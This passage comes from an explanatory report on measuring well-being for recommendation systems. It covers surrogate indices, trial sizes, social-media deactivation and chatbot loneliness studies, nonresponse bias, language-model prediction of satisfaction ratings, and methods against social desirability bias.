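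Experiments don't need to trace the effects of single videos, because they compare the average answers of two randomly chosen groups. But the answers change little, even when the questions are much more closely related to the product than life satisfaction is. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to ranking by "meaningful interactions" increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. An internal Facebook document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

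Narrower questions work better. At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it much harder to raise general well-being. Another suggested asking users about whole sessions, which is broader than asking about single items but narrower than asking about their lives.

### Predicting well-being from short-term signals

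Companies face the same difficulty with any slow outcome, including retention, and often respond by using a surrogate. This is a short-term signal that they use because it predicts the long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry practice, describes the simplest kind, which takes the short-term effect on a measure and multiplies it by a conversion factor to estimate the long-term effect on the same measure. A "surrogate index" combines several signals:

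1. The company takes past data in which it knows both the short-term signals and the long-term outcome, and trains a model to predict the outcome from the signals.
2. It runs a new experiment for a week or two and records the signals.
3. It uses the model to predict the long-term outcome for everyone in the experiment.
4. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

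Suppose that in past data, each extra point on a "time well spent" rating was associated with 0.1 points more life satisfaction six months later. If a new ranking raises the rating by 0.3 points, the company predicts a gain of 0.03 points in life satisfaction.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this step. Comparability means the relationship in the old data still holds in the new experiment. Surrogacy means that once we know the signals, also knowing which group someone was in doesn't help us predict their long-term outcome. Surrogacy fails if the new ranking also keeps people up later, which lowers their life satisfaction by 0.05 points without affecting their ratings. The true effect would then be −0.02, although the company had predicted an improvement.

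Hidden causes can break surrogacy even when every effect passes through the signal. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service. Customers with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so past data exaggerate how much extra viewing helps retention. With well-being, having close friends might be such a hidden cause, making people both happier and more likely to enjoy their feeds.

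The paper also describes a "surrogate paradox", in which the signal improves and the outcome gets worse. Suppose a service has 900 loyal subscribers who watch ten hours a week and 100 wavering ones who watch four. A redesign has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watched by each loyal subscriber | 10 | 12 |
| Hours watched by each wavering subscriber | 4 | 3 |
| Average hours | 9.4 | 11.1 |
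| Loyal subscribers who stay | 891 | 891 |
| Wavering subscribers who stay | 60 | 50 |
| Total who stay | 951 | 941 |

Viewing rises by 18%, but the service loses ten more customers. Average ratings of a feed could similarly rise while a small group of users became much less happy.

Surrogates can still be useful. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked the method against 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, being able to run more short tests was worth the loss of reliability. But such a check requires a record of the long-term outcome. A company automatically records who stays, but to measure well-being it would have to survey the same people for months or years. And once a ranking system starts to maximise a surrogate, the relationship between the surrogate and the long-term outcome can change, as happened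 with comments at Facebook.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually express effects on well-being in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. The average would rise by that much if one person in ten moved up one point.

Two conventions determine how many people a trial needs. A significance level of 5% means that if there is no effect, the trial will wrongly report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if there is an effect of the expected size, the trial will detect it four times out of five. For two groups of equal size and an effect of d standard deviations:

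Respondents per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The last column assumes that 2% of those invited answer, roughly the response rate for Kuaishou's one-tap question.

| Effect | Respondents per group | Invitations per group |
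|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 2 million |

Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces the number of people a trial needs, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the trial needs 36% fewer people, or about 25,100 per group to detect an effect of 0.02 SD, though each person has to answer twice.

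### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Trials that remove a platform should have larger effects than trials that rearrange it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users reported higher well-being. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views, changes that some people might not welcome.

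Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found small effects in a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter of each sample could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for one week. Participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, from "never" to "all of the time".

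The longer break from Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a 2021 meta-analysis improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD. Using the formula above, adjusted for unequal groups, the Facebook trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.045 SD, so even a trial this large was only just big enough to detect the effect it found.

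According to phone records, people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way. This helps explain the results, because the trial compared Instagram with other apps more than with life offline. The effect of leaving Facebook seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and that of leaving Instagram from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

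### Changing the ranking

If five more weeks without Facebook improve people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, a reordered feed might be expected to do less. A third of that effect would be 0.02 SD, and a trial of ranking might need 39,200 answers per group to detect it. But a ranking that removed Facebook's harms and kept its benefits could in principle do more good than leaving, which removes both.

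No published trial has found such a ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD). In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had gone without its "meaningful interactions" ranking changes for six months. It found no difference in general well-being between them and the others. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 SD. If only a tenth of the people were in the comparison group, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.03 SD. An Instagram study of hiding "like" counts found that people reported 2% fewer unfavourable comparisons with others, but found no change in well-being.

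*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users in 2024. It found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. Positive experiences on a platform are narrower than well-being and probably easier to change. Six equal groups would have had about 1,560 people each. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD between two groups, but not the much smaller effects on well-being that other trials suggest.

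### Two readings of "no difference"

The simplest reading is that ranking has little effect on how people's lives go. Health, work and relationships matter far more, and people who dislike a feed can scroll past a bad post or open another app. Facebook's 2018 survey supports this because it was large enough to detect even a fairly small effect and tested one of the biggest ranking changes the company had made.

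The other reading is that the effects exist but trials on individuals can't detect them. A harm to a small group can disappear in the average. Diet videos, for example, may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder but harmless to most people. If a ranking lowers well-being by 0.2 SD among 5% of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 SD, and a trial on everyone would need about 157,000 answers per group to detect it. A trial restricted to the vulnerable 5% would need about 390. Very small average effects can also matter when they reach many people. On a ten-point scale with an SD of 2, a gain of 0.02 SD for 100 million users equals the total gain from four million people each moving up by one point.

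Some effects never show up as a difference between the groups, however many people answer. When Facebook changes one person's feed, that person's friends still use the old one and publishers still write for the ranking most people have, so both groups share the same social environment. If a ranking makes everyone's news angrier or leads teenagers to meet less often, it harms the comparison group as well. To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feed for whole schools or towns and compare them with others.

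Facebook's early spread was a rough version of that experiment, because the site reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found in 2022 that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This supports the second reading, but Facebook had no news feed then, so the finding doesn't show how ranking posts affects mental health.

The trials are therefore good evidence against large, quick effects on the average user, but weak evidence about vulnerable groups and even weaker evidence about changes that affect a whole community at once.

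### Chatbots and loneliness

Trials of chatbots have mostly measured loneliness, a narrower outcome than life satisfaction. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Each participant was supposed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

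Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but people also spent less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as the holidays or the time of year. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely or sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the link doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more. Few participants were heavy users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

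Among participants with equal daily use, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. But the voices also changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the comparison is therefore between unusually keen text users and typical users of the expressive voice, so holding time constant loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

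Later work has not settled the question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters. Its well-being scale had six items, including "I feel lonely", which was scored in reverse. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the site, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it.

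In the experiments that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews, the measured benefit of an AI companion depends heavily on what it is compared with. Talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness companion reported better well-being than those who did not. But in another study, texting an AI every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen participant, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person. A companion may therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone but harm someone who would have called a friend.

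## Who answers, and what asking costs

Most people who see a survey ignore it. At Kuaishou, under 2% responded. If the people who respond differ from those who don't in what the survey measures, the result will be wrong even when every answer is honest. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias.

Suppose a video site has a million users, half of them satisfied. It surveys them all, and 3% of the satisfied users answer but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones. The site gets 15,000 satisfied answers and 5,000 dissatisfied ones, so it reports that 75% of its users are satisfied.

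A general formula gives the size of the error:

Bias of the respondents' average = Cov(p, y) / average of p

Here y is a person's answer (1 for satisfied, 0 for dissatisfied) and p is their response propensity, the probability that they answer if asked. The covariance is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages. In the example, that is 0.015 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dividing by the average propensity of 0.02 gives 0.25, so the survey is off by 25 percentage points.

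### Why the response rate says little about bias

The result in the example is biased because satisfied users are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied users. If 60% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users answered, the response rate would rise from 2% to 40%, but the site would still report that 75% of users were satisfied. If only 1% of each group answered, it would correctly report 50%.

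Real surveys show the same weak connection. In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008), Groves and Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies that had measured the bias, for instance by checking official records on people who had not responded. They found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). The Council also describes a test in which the Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, alongside a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

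A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census did. A survey can also be accurate on one question and badly biased on another. People who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, for example, so surveys exaggerate how common volunteering is. A site's survey might therefore measure its users' favourite topics well but their satisfaction badly.

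### Why more answers do not help

With 20,000 answers, the site in the example would report satisfaction of 75% with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. That margin covers only random sampling error. The textbook chapter *Unit non-response* points out that nonresponse bias does not shrink as the sample grows. A larger survey would therefore only make the site more confident in the wrong figure. If the site picked four users at random and all of them answered, its typical error would be 25 points (0.5/√4), the same as its error with 20,000 answers.

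Something similar happened in India in 2021, when two surveys estimated the share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares both with official vaccination records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overestimated the share by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller one, with a median sample of 2,700, overestimated it by 14.

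When few people answer a survey, even a tiny correlation between people's views and whether they answer can distort the result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a large American poll on the 2024 presidential election. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and responding to the poll was around −0.003 in a typical state. If 1,000 people out of a million answer, a correlation that small shifts a result near 50% by almost five points.

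### The customers who gave no rating

People who ignore a survey usually leave nothing to compare with the answers of those who respond. Customer service is an exception, because customers who don't rate a conversation still leave a transcript. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined 8,880 support sessions that a global consumer-goods company handled for one of its brands in 30 days. Customers had rated only 537 of them, about 6%. Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1, a language model, to estimate the customer's satisfaction in every session from the transcript, on a scale from 1 to 5.

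The satisfaction estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the others. The model's estimates for customers who gave ratings were also higher for happiness with the agent (4.00 against 3.42) and lower for the effort of getting help (2.43 against 3.00). Satisfaction across all the sessions averages about 2.95, so a manager who looked only at rated sessions would overestimate it by about two-thirds of a point.

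These figures depend on the accuracy of the model's labels. In 385 rated chats, the labels had a correlation of 0.65 with the customers' own ratings, and the errors in each direction almost exactly cancelled out. That is accurate enough to compare the averages of large groups, but not to judge one customer. Leaving out every chat where the model and the customer differed by two points or more raises the correlation to 0.914, but removing the worst errors makes any method look more accurate, and Hong and Potteiger accept that the higher correlation doesn't validate the labels.

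A more serious problem is that nobody could check the model's satisfaction scores for customers who gave no rating. Hong and Potteiger read the 83 chats with the largest errors and found that the model often gave a low score because the customer's problem was unresolved, while the customer gave a high one for a smooth handover to someone who could help. If unresolved problems are more common in the unrated sessions, this error would make those customers look less satisfied than they were. The scores for agents and effort add little support, because the same model produced them and they correlate closely with its satisfaction scores.

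Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the labels. They used one model and one prompt and did not repeat the run. Satisfied customers were plausibly more likely to give ratings, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The company could test this by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen customers who gave no rating and persuading nearly all of them to answer.

The bias can also go the other way. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), which analyses comments from users of the software company SAP, notes that voluntary feedback often skews negative. A company therefore can't correct its own survey with an adjustment calculated for someone else's.

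### What the corrections assume

Inviting people at random keeps volunteers from dominating the results, but the average is unbiased only if people's willingness to answer is unrelated to what they would say. The site in the example got 75% even though it invited everyone and so introduced no bias in choosing whom to ask.

Three other corrections use what the site already knows about all its users, such as how often they visit:

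- **Weighting to population totals** makes each group count in proportion to its share of users. If light users are half of all users but a quarter of respondents, the site gives their answers more weight.
- **Inverse-propensity weighting** estimates each person's probability of answering and divides by it. An answer from someone with a 2% probability counts as 50 answers.
- **Imputation** fills in each missing answer with a prediction based on similar people who did respond.

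All three assume that among people who look the same in the site's records, those who answer and those who don't would give the same answers on average. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Sverchkov notes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most corrections rely on this assumption, though a person's chance of responding often depends on what they would answer.

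Suppose half the site's users are heavy users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and half are light users, 20% of whom are satisfied, so overall satisfaction is still 50%. In the first column below, heavy users are three times as likely to answer as light users, whether or not they are satisfied. In the second, satisfied users are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, whether they are heavy or light users.

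| | Usage determines who answers | Satisfaction determines who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who answer | 3% | 2.6% |
| Light users who answer | 1% | 1.4% |
| Satisfied, among heavy users who answer | 80% | 92% |
| Satisfied, among light users who answer | 20% | 43% |
| Result without correction | 65% | 75% |
| Result after any of the three corrections | 50% | 68% |

The corrections recover the true figure when usage determines who answers, but remove only about a quarter of the error when satisfaction does. In the second case, they would remove none of the error if heavy and light users were equally satisfied. The three methods agree here because they all use the same information, which is how heavy a user each person is. They could give different results with richer records, but more elaborate calculations wouldn't make up for the missing information.

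The site could get back to 50% by counting each satisfied answer as 33 people and each dissatisfied answer as 100. But it would need to know that only 1% of dissatisfied users answer, which it can't learn from the survey.

Women were more likely than men to answer an American survey on adult education, and weighting the answers by sex solved the problem, according to the National Research Council. Weighting fails for surveys of volunteering, because volunteers and non-volunteers respond at different rates even when they are of the same age, sex and background. Meta weights the survey answers it uses to rank short videos, but still lists bias in how it samples users and delivers surveys as a problem to reduce.

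### When the answer itself decides who responds

Some newer methods drop the assumption that answers are missing at random. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) develops one for volunteer surveys by combining them with a random survey that records only background characteristics. Any such method needs some other assumption about how people's answers affect their willingness to respond, because researchers can't measure that effect without the missing answers.

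How respondents felt about being interviewed may hint at how people who refused would have answered. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses respondents' ratings of the interview, on a seven-level scale, as a sign of how willing they were to take part. If people who disliked the interview also gave gloomier answers, people who refused altogether may have been gloomier still. For one question in an American election survey, the correction moved the results modestly towards "gotten worse". However, people who disliked the interview but took part may have little in common with people who never took part.

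A more modest approach is to report how the result would change under different assumptions. If 75% of respondents are satisfied, the true figure depends on how much more likely satisfied users are to answer:

| Satisfied users' likelihood of answering, compared with dissatisfied users' | True share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Equal | 75% |
| Twice as likely | 60% |
| Three times as likely | 50% |
| Five times as likely | 37.5% |

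Experiments that compare two versions of a feed are less vulnerable to this bias, because much of it is the same in both groups. If a new ranking raised satisfaction from 50% to 55%, and response rates stayed at 3% for satisfied users and 1% for the others, the survey would show a rise from 75% to 78.6%, which is in the right direction but somewhat too small.

A new ranking can also change who answers the survey. If it made no one more satisfied but reduced the response rate of dissatisfied users from 1% to 0.96%, the reported share of satisfied users would rise by about 1%. That is as large as the larger of the two gains in "satisfied" answers that Kuaishou reported for its survey-trained ranking. A platform should check whether overall response rates differ between users with the old ranking and users with the new one, although equal rates would not rule out a change in who was answering.

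### Interruption, fatigue and payment

A survey takes attention even from people who never answer it. At a response rate of 2%, fifty people see the question for each one who replies. If ignoring it takes one second, the other 49 spend almost a minute on it in total. Asking more often would bring in more answers at first, but it may also teach people to dismiss the question without reading it.

POPROX, an academic platform for testing news recommendations, shows how hard it is to keep the costs of asking low enough. Since January 2025, it has emailed subscribers a daily selection of Associated Press articles. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the platform can't rely on clicks because many subscribers read only the headlines. Someone who found the newsletter useful may therefore leave the same record as someone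 who ignored it. Researchers can also use surveys to ask why people liked an article, or whether the newsletter is helping them develop new interests.

Subscribers get a short weekly survey, designed to take little of their time. For four weeks the questions cover their experience of the newsletter and whether it meets their needs, and in the fifth they cover personal characteristics. Each topic has one question, taken from a longer, tested questionnaire. Even so, Higley and colleagues report "very low engagement" with the surveys and are considering whether to offer incentives.

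The short format's single question usually gives a less reliable measurement than several questions about the same thing would, because a misreading or a passing mood affects the result more. The rotation also leaves long gaps between answers. If a topic comes up every five weeks and a subscriber answers one survey in ten, POPROX gets that person's view of it about once a year, so a month-long experiment could easily end before they answered. Higley and colleagues found little published research to help with this, since much of what companies know about getting customers to answer surveys is proprietary.

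Payment may bring in people who would otherwise ignore the questions, but it is expensive when effects are small. The trial in the previous section that needed 39,200 answers per group would cost about $157,000 at $2 an answer. Payment may also attract people who rush through the questions, so a higher response rate would not prove that the results had improved.

Persisting with reluctant people has a similar drawback, because their answers can reduce nonresponse bias while adding a different kind of error. The National Research Council cites a 2010 study of two American household surveys, which found that people who were less likely to respond gave lower-quality answers to some questions. For example, they skipped more questions or gave rounder numbers.

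A small survey with careful follow-up may still be the better use of money. Suppose the site in the example invites 500 random users and, after reminders and payment, gets answers from 90% of the satisfied ones and 70% of the dissatisfied ones. It would report that 56% are satisfied, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is much closer to the truth than the 75% it got from 20,000 answers. The benefit depends on the follow-up reaching dissatisfied users, since reminders that persuade only satisfied ones would make the bias worse.

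### People who have already left

Weighting cannot correct for people who have no chance of answering. A survey inside an app never reaches someone who deleted the app because they hated it. If 100,000 of the site's 500,000 dissatisfied users left, satisfaction among the remaining users would rise from 50% to about 56% although nobody had become happier, and a survey would show that rise even if every remaining user answered.

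Surveying the same people repeatedly helps with this, because the site has earlier answers from those who drop out. If they had been less satisfied than those who continued, the site can adjust for that. It can also email people who close their accounts. Neither method reaches people who tried the site once and left before the site surveyed them.

### Predicting the answer instead of asking

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid these problems. If a model can use what someone has already written to predict how they would have answered, a company can get a score for every customer without interrupting any of them.

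In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tested how well models can guess people's ratings from text that is about as helpful as it could be. They used 9,961 post-game surveys in which fans of five Major League Baseball teams rated their experience from 0 to 10 and explained the rating in their own words. Models from OpenAI then read only the explanation and guessed the rating.

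With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point 67% of the time. A prompt that told it not to penalise minor complaints too heavily raised this to 69%. With that prompt, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 67% and a smaller model 61%. Accuracy depended far more on what the fan had written. With the better prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point on 86% of comments with only positive words, but on 44% of those with only negative ones.

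Accuracy within one point is an easy test to pass here, because most fans gave high ratings. Guessing 9 for every fan would have been within one point 65% of the time. The predictions were still informative, since their correlation with the ratings was 0.82. They identified about 94% of the fans who reported a poor experience, but only 57% of the fans they flagged had reported one.

When the model was wrong by two points or more, its guess was too low 86% of the time. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and their team won, but that they had a very unpleasant experience with a vendor. The fan rated the day 8 and the model predicted 4. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may have learned from online reviews that complaints go with low scores, and a better prompt can partly correct this. People also write about whatever stood out, often without saying how much it mattered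 to them overall, and a better model can't recover that information if it isn't in the comment.

The SAP research reached a similar conclusion. Users satisfied with a product often commented on a single fault, and Loop and colleagues found that the tone of comments did not reliably reflect satisfaction. They conclude that companies need to ask about satisfaction explicitly.

Predictions are more useful when a company checks them against real answers. It can average the predictions for all its customers, then ask a random sample and add the average difference between their answers and the predictions:

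Estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the predictions average 2.95, and 400 randomly chosen customers give ratings that average 0.2 points higher than predicted. The estimate is then 3.15. If the predictions are reasonably accurate, this method needs fewer answers than a survey alone. But nearly everyone in the sample has to respond, or nonresponse will bias the correction too.

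Even this works only where people have written something informative. The baseball fans had all agreed to write about their day, and the support customers had contacted the company about a problem. Dana, who watches celebrity gossip in the evenings, writes nothing, so a model could predict her answer only from what she watched, how long she stayed and what similar viewers said. If she is unhappier with her evenings than viewers with the same history who do answer, the prediction will not reflect that.

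## Social desirability and other distortions in the answers

Even if every user of a video site answered its survey, eliminating nonresponse bias, the answers could still mislead because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. Dana, who watches celebrity gossip, might tell the site that she wants more serious news because she would be embarrassed to say anything else.

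In *The Self-Report Method*, Paulhus and Vazire distinguish two forms of this bias: impression management, which is conscious and includes exaggerating, faking and lying, and self-deception, which is unconscious, so people believe their own flattering answers. Delroy Paulhus tested the distinction in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), using questionnaires that detect implausibly flattering answers. Students scored higher when they answered publicly than anonymously, and the increase was largest on the questionnaires that mainly measured impression management. Anonymity should therefore reduce deliberate exaggeration, but people who believe their flattering answers will still give them.

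### What "I want more serious news" can mean

Social desirability matters most for aspirations, because there is little to check them against. If Dana says she wants more serious news and her log contains none, she could mean any of these things:

- She values understanding public affairs, and would still do so on reflection.
- She thinks that serious people ought to watch the news, as her father taught her, but doesn't care about it herself.
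- She wants to look well informed.

More news might help her in the first case and would probably bore her in the others. These cases look the same in the log, and the gap between her words and her behaviour doesn't show dishonesty, since a sincere aspiration produces the same gap. A site that discounted every flattering answer would therefore ignore many of the aspirations it had asked about.

One of these meanings can also turn into another. Paulhus and Vazire note that a self-presentation can become part of a person's honest self-image if they repeat it often enough. Someone who has claimed for years to care about the news may come to care about it.

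The size of this bias depends on what people stand to gain. Paulhus and Vazire see little reason to worry about it when students or volunteers answer with nothing at stake, whereas a job applicant has an obvious motive to exaggerate. A one-tap survey is closer to the first case, but an interview about people's goals or a discussion with strangers gives them more reason to try to look good.

### Making honesty easier

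One possible remedy is to measure each person's tendency to flatter themselves and subtract it from their other answers. Researchers measure it with flattering statements that are unlikely to be true, such as "My first impressions about people are always right." Paulhus and Vazire advise against this correction because some people really do have unusually desirable traits, so subtracting the score removes real differences between people along with the bias.

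Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* says this problem is still unsolved. The lab has turned to "overclaiming" tests, which ask people how familiar they are with things, some of which don't exist. A site could include an invented programme in a list of news shows and see whether Dana claims to know it. This would show whether she exaggerates her knowledge, but not whether she wants to learn more.

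Paulhus and Vazire prefer to prevent the bias, for example by making answers anonymous. Anonymity reduces precision only a little when a site just needs an average. But the site can't use an anonymous answer to change Dana's feed. If it keeps her name with the answer, she has to trust the site not to embarrass her.

A site can also offer a choice between equally respectable options, such as investigative reports and science documentaries. Neither choice makes Dana look better, so she has less reason to distort her answer. But the site can't learn from this question that she would rather watch gossip than either.

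An indirect question asks about other people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where platform staff reported often finding significant differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. The indirect version lets someone mention anger without admitting to it. But Dana may correctly think that a post would anger most people even though it didn't anger her. Her answer mixes her own reaction with her beliefs about others, and the site can't separate the two.

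### Hiding each person's answer

Two other methods let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer to the researcher. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists, lists both as common types of survey experiment.

In a list experiment, researchers show one random group four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. Another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would rather watch celebrity gossip than the news." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.5, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 60% of people. This works only if adding the statement doesn't change how people count the others. And if all five statements are true of someone in the second group, an honest answer reveals that the sensitive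 one is.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides the answer with a random device. In one version, each person privately rolls a die before answering the question about gossip. They say "yes" if they roll a 1, "no" if they roll a 6, and tell the truth otherwise. If π is the share of people who truly prefer gossip:

Share who say "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

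π = (share who say "yes" − 1/6) / (4/6)

Suppose 567 of 1,000 people say "yes". Then π = (0.567 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.60, so about 60% prefer gossip, although nobody knows which of the "yes" answers were due to the die.

The extra randomness makes both methods less precise than a direct question that everyone answers honestly. This table assumes that 60% prefer gossip and that the counts in the list experiment have a standard deviation of 1:

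| Method | Margin of error with 1,000 people | People needed for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response | 4.6 points | 2,300 |
| List experiment | 12.4 points | 17,000 |

The loss of precision may be worthwhile if a direct question would be badly biased. But the method depends on people following the instructions, and some won't say "yes" to an embarrassing question even when the die tells them to. If a tenth of people always said "no", the estimate in the example would fall from 60% to about 51%.

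Neither method gives a site a reliable label for one person. If Dana reports that two statements on the list are true, the site can't tell whether she counted the one about gossip. With the die, one answer in six is wrong on average. If she says "yes", the chance that she prefers gossip rises from 60% to 88%, and if she says "no", it falls to 23%. A ranking model could learn from many such answers because their error rate is known, but it would need more of them, and platforms already get few. Asking Dana the same question twenty times, with a new roll each time, would reveal her preference and so remove the protection that was meant to make her answer honestly.

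The methods also can't correct self-deception. If Dana sincerely but wrongly believes that she prefers the news, the die will not change her answer.

### Choosing a feed for someone else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce social desirability bias by asking people to design a feed for an imaginary person. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, they interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In an earlier survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to any they liked. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among these according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

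The researchers looked for people who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. In the interviews, these people chose one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They named the values that should guide that user's feed, then selected and ranked posts from a set of 15. They compared their ranking with the same posts ranked by engagement.

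The feeds that participants designed put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking less than random selections did. Their mix of political views was about as wide as the engagement ranking's. Participants mostly preferred their own feeds, but this is weak evidence because they had just built them and could tell which was which. Four of the 20 participants produced feeds close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they thought like a company trying to keep its users, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

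Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap between their words and their behaviour, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. The study therefore can't show how people without a gap would design a feed. It also can't establish how common the gap is. Of the 38 people tested for a gap, 34 had one, but the test may be easy to meet. Ten coins for eight posts is little more than one each. If the researchers applied the limit to each type of post, someone who spread the coins evenly and reacted to one dubious post could count as having a gap.

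A feed designed for someone else may reflect the designer's own preferences. Some participants chose an imaginary user they identified with, and participants' own coin allocations were closer to the feeds they designed than to the engagement ranking. But the coin allocations are also stated preferences, so a wish to look good could have influenced both the allocations and the feeds.

Participants also tried to set their own tastes aside. One liberal kept conservative sources in the feed because they suited the imaginary user. Others included posts they thought would be good for that user to see. This fits the task, which Kim and colleagues designed to learn what people think should guide a feed rather than what they personally prefer. Dana could sincerely recommend news for a stranger's feed and still want gossip in her own.

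Participants may also have tried to make a good impression, because they explained their choices to a researcher on a recorded video call. Recommending accurate news to others can make someone look good, just as claiming to watch it can. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that asking about imaginary users may have made the answers less representative of how people think about their own feeds. A stronger test would ask the same people to design one feed for a stranger and another that they would then have to use for a month.

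### Answers that cost nothing

People can also misjudge or exaggerate what they want because the answer has no consequences. Economists have measured this effect, called hypothetical bias, by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the offer is real.

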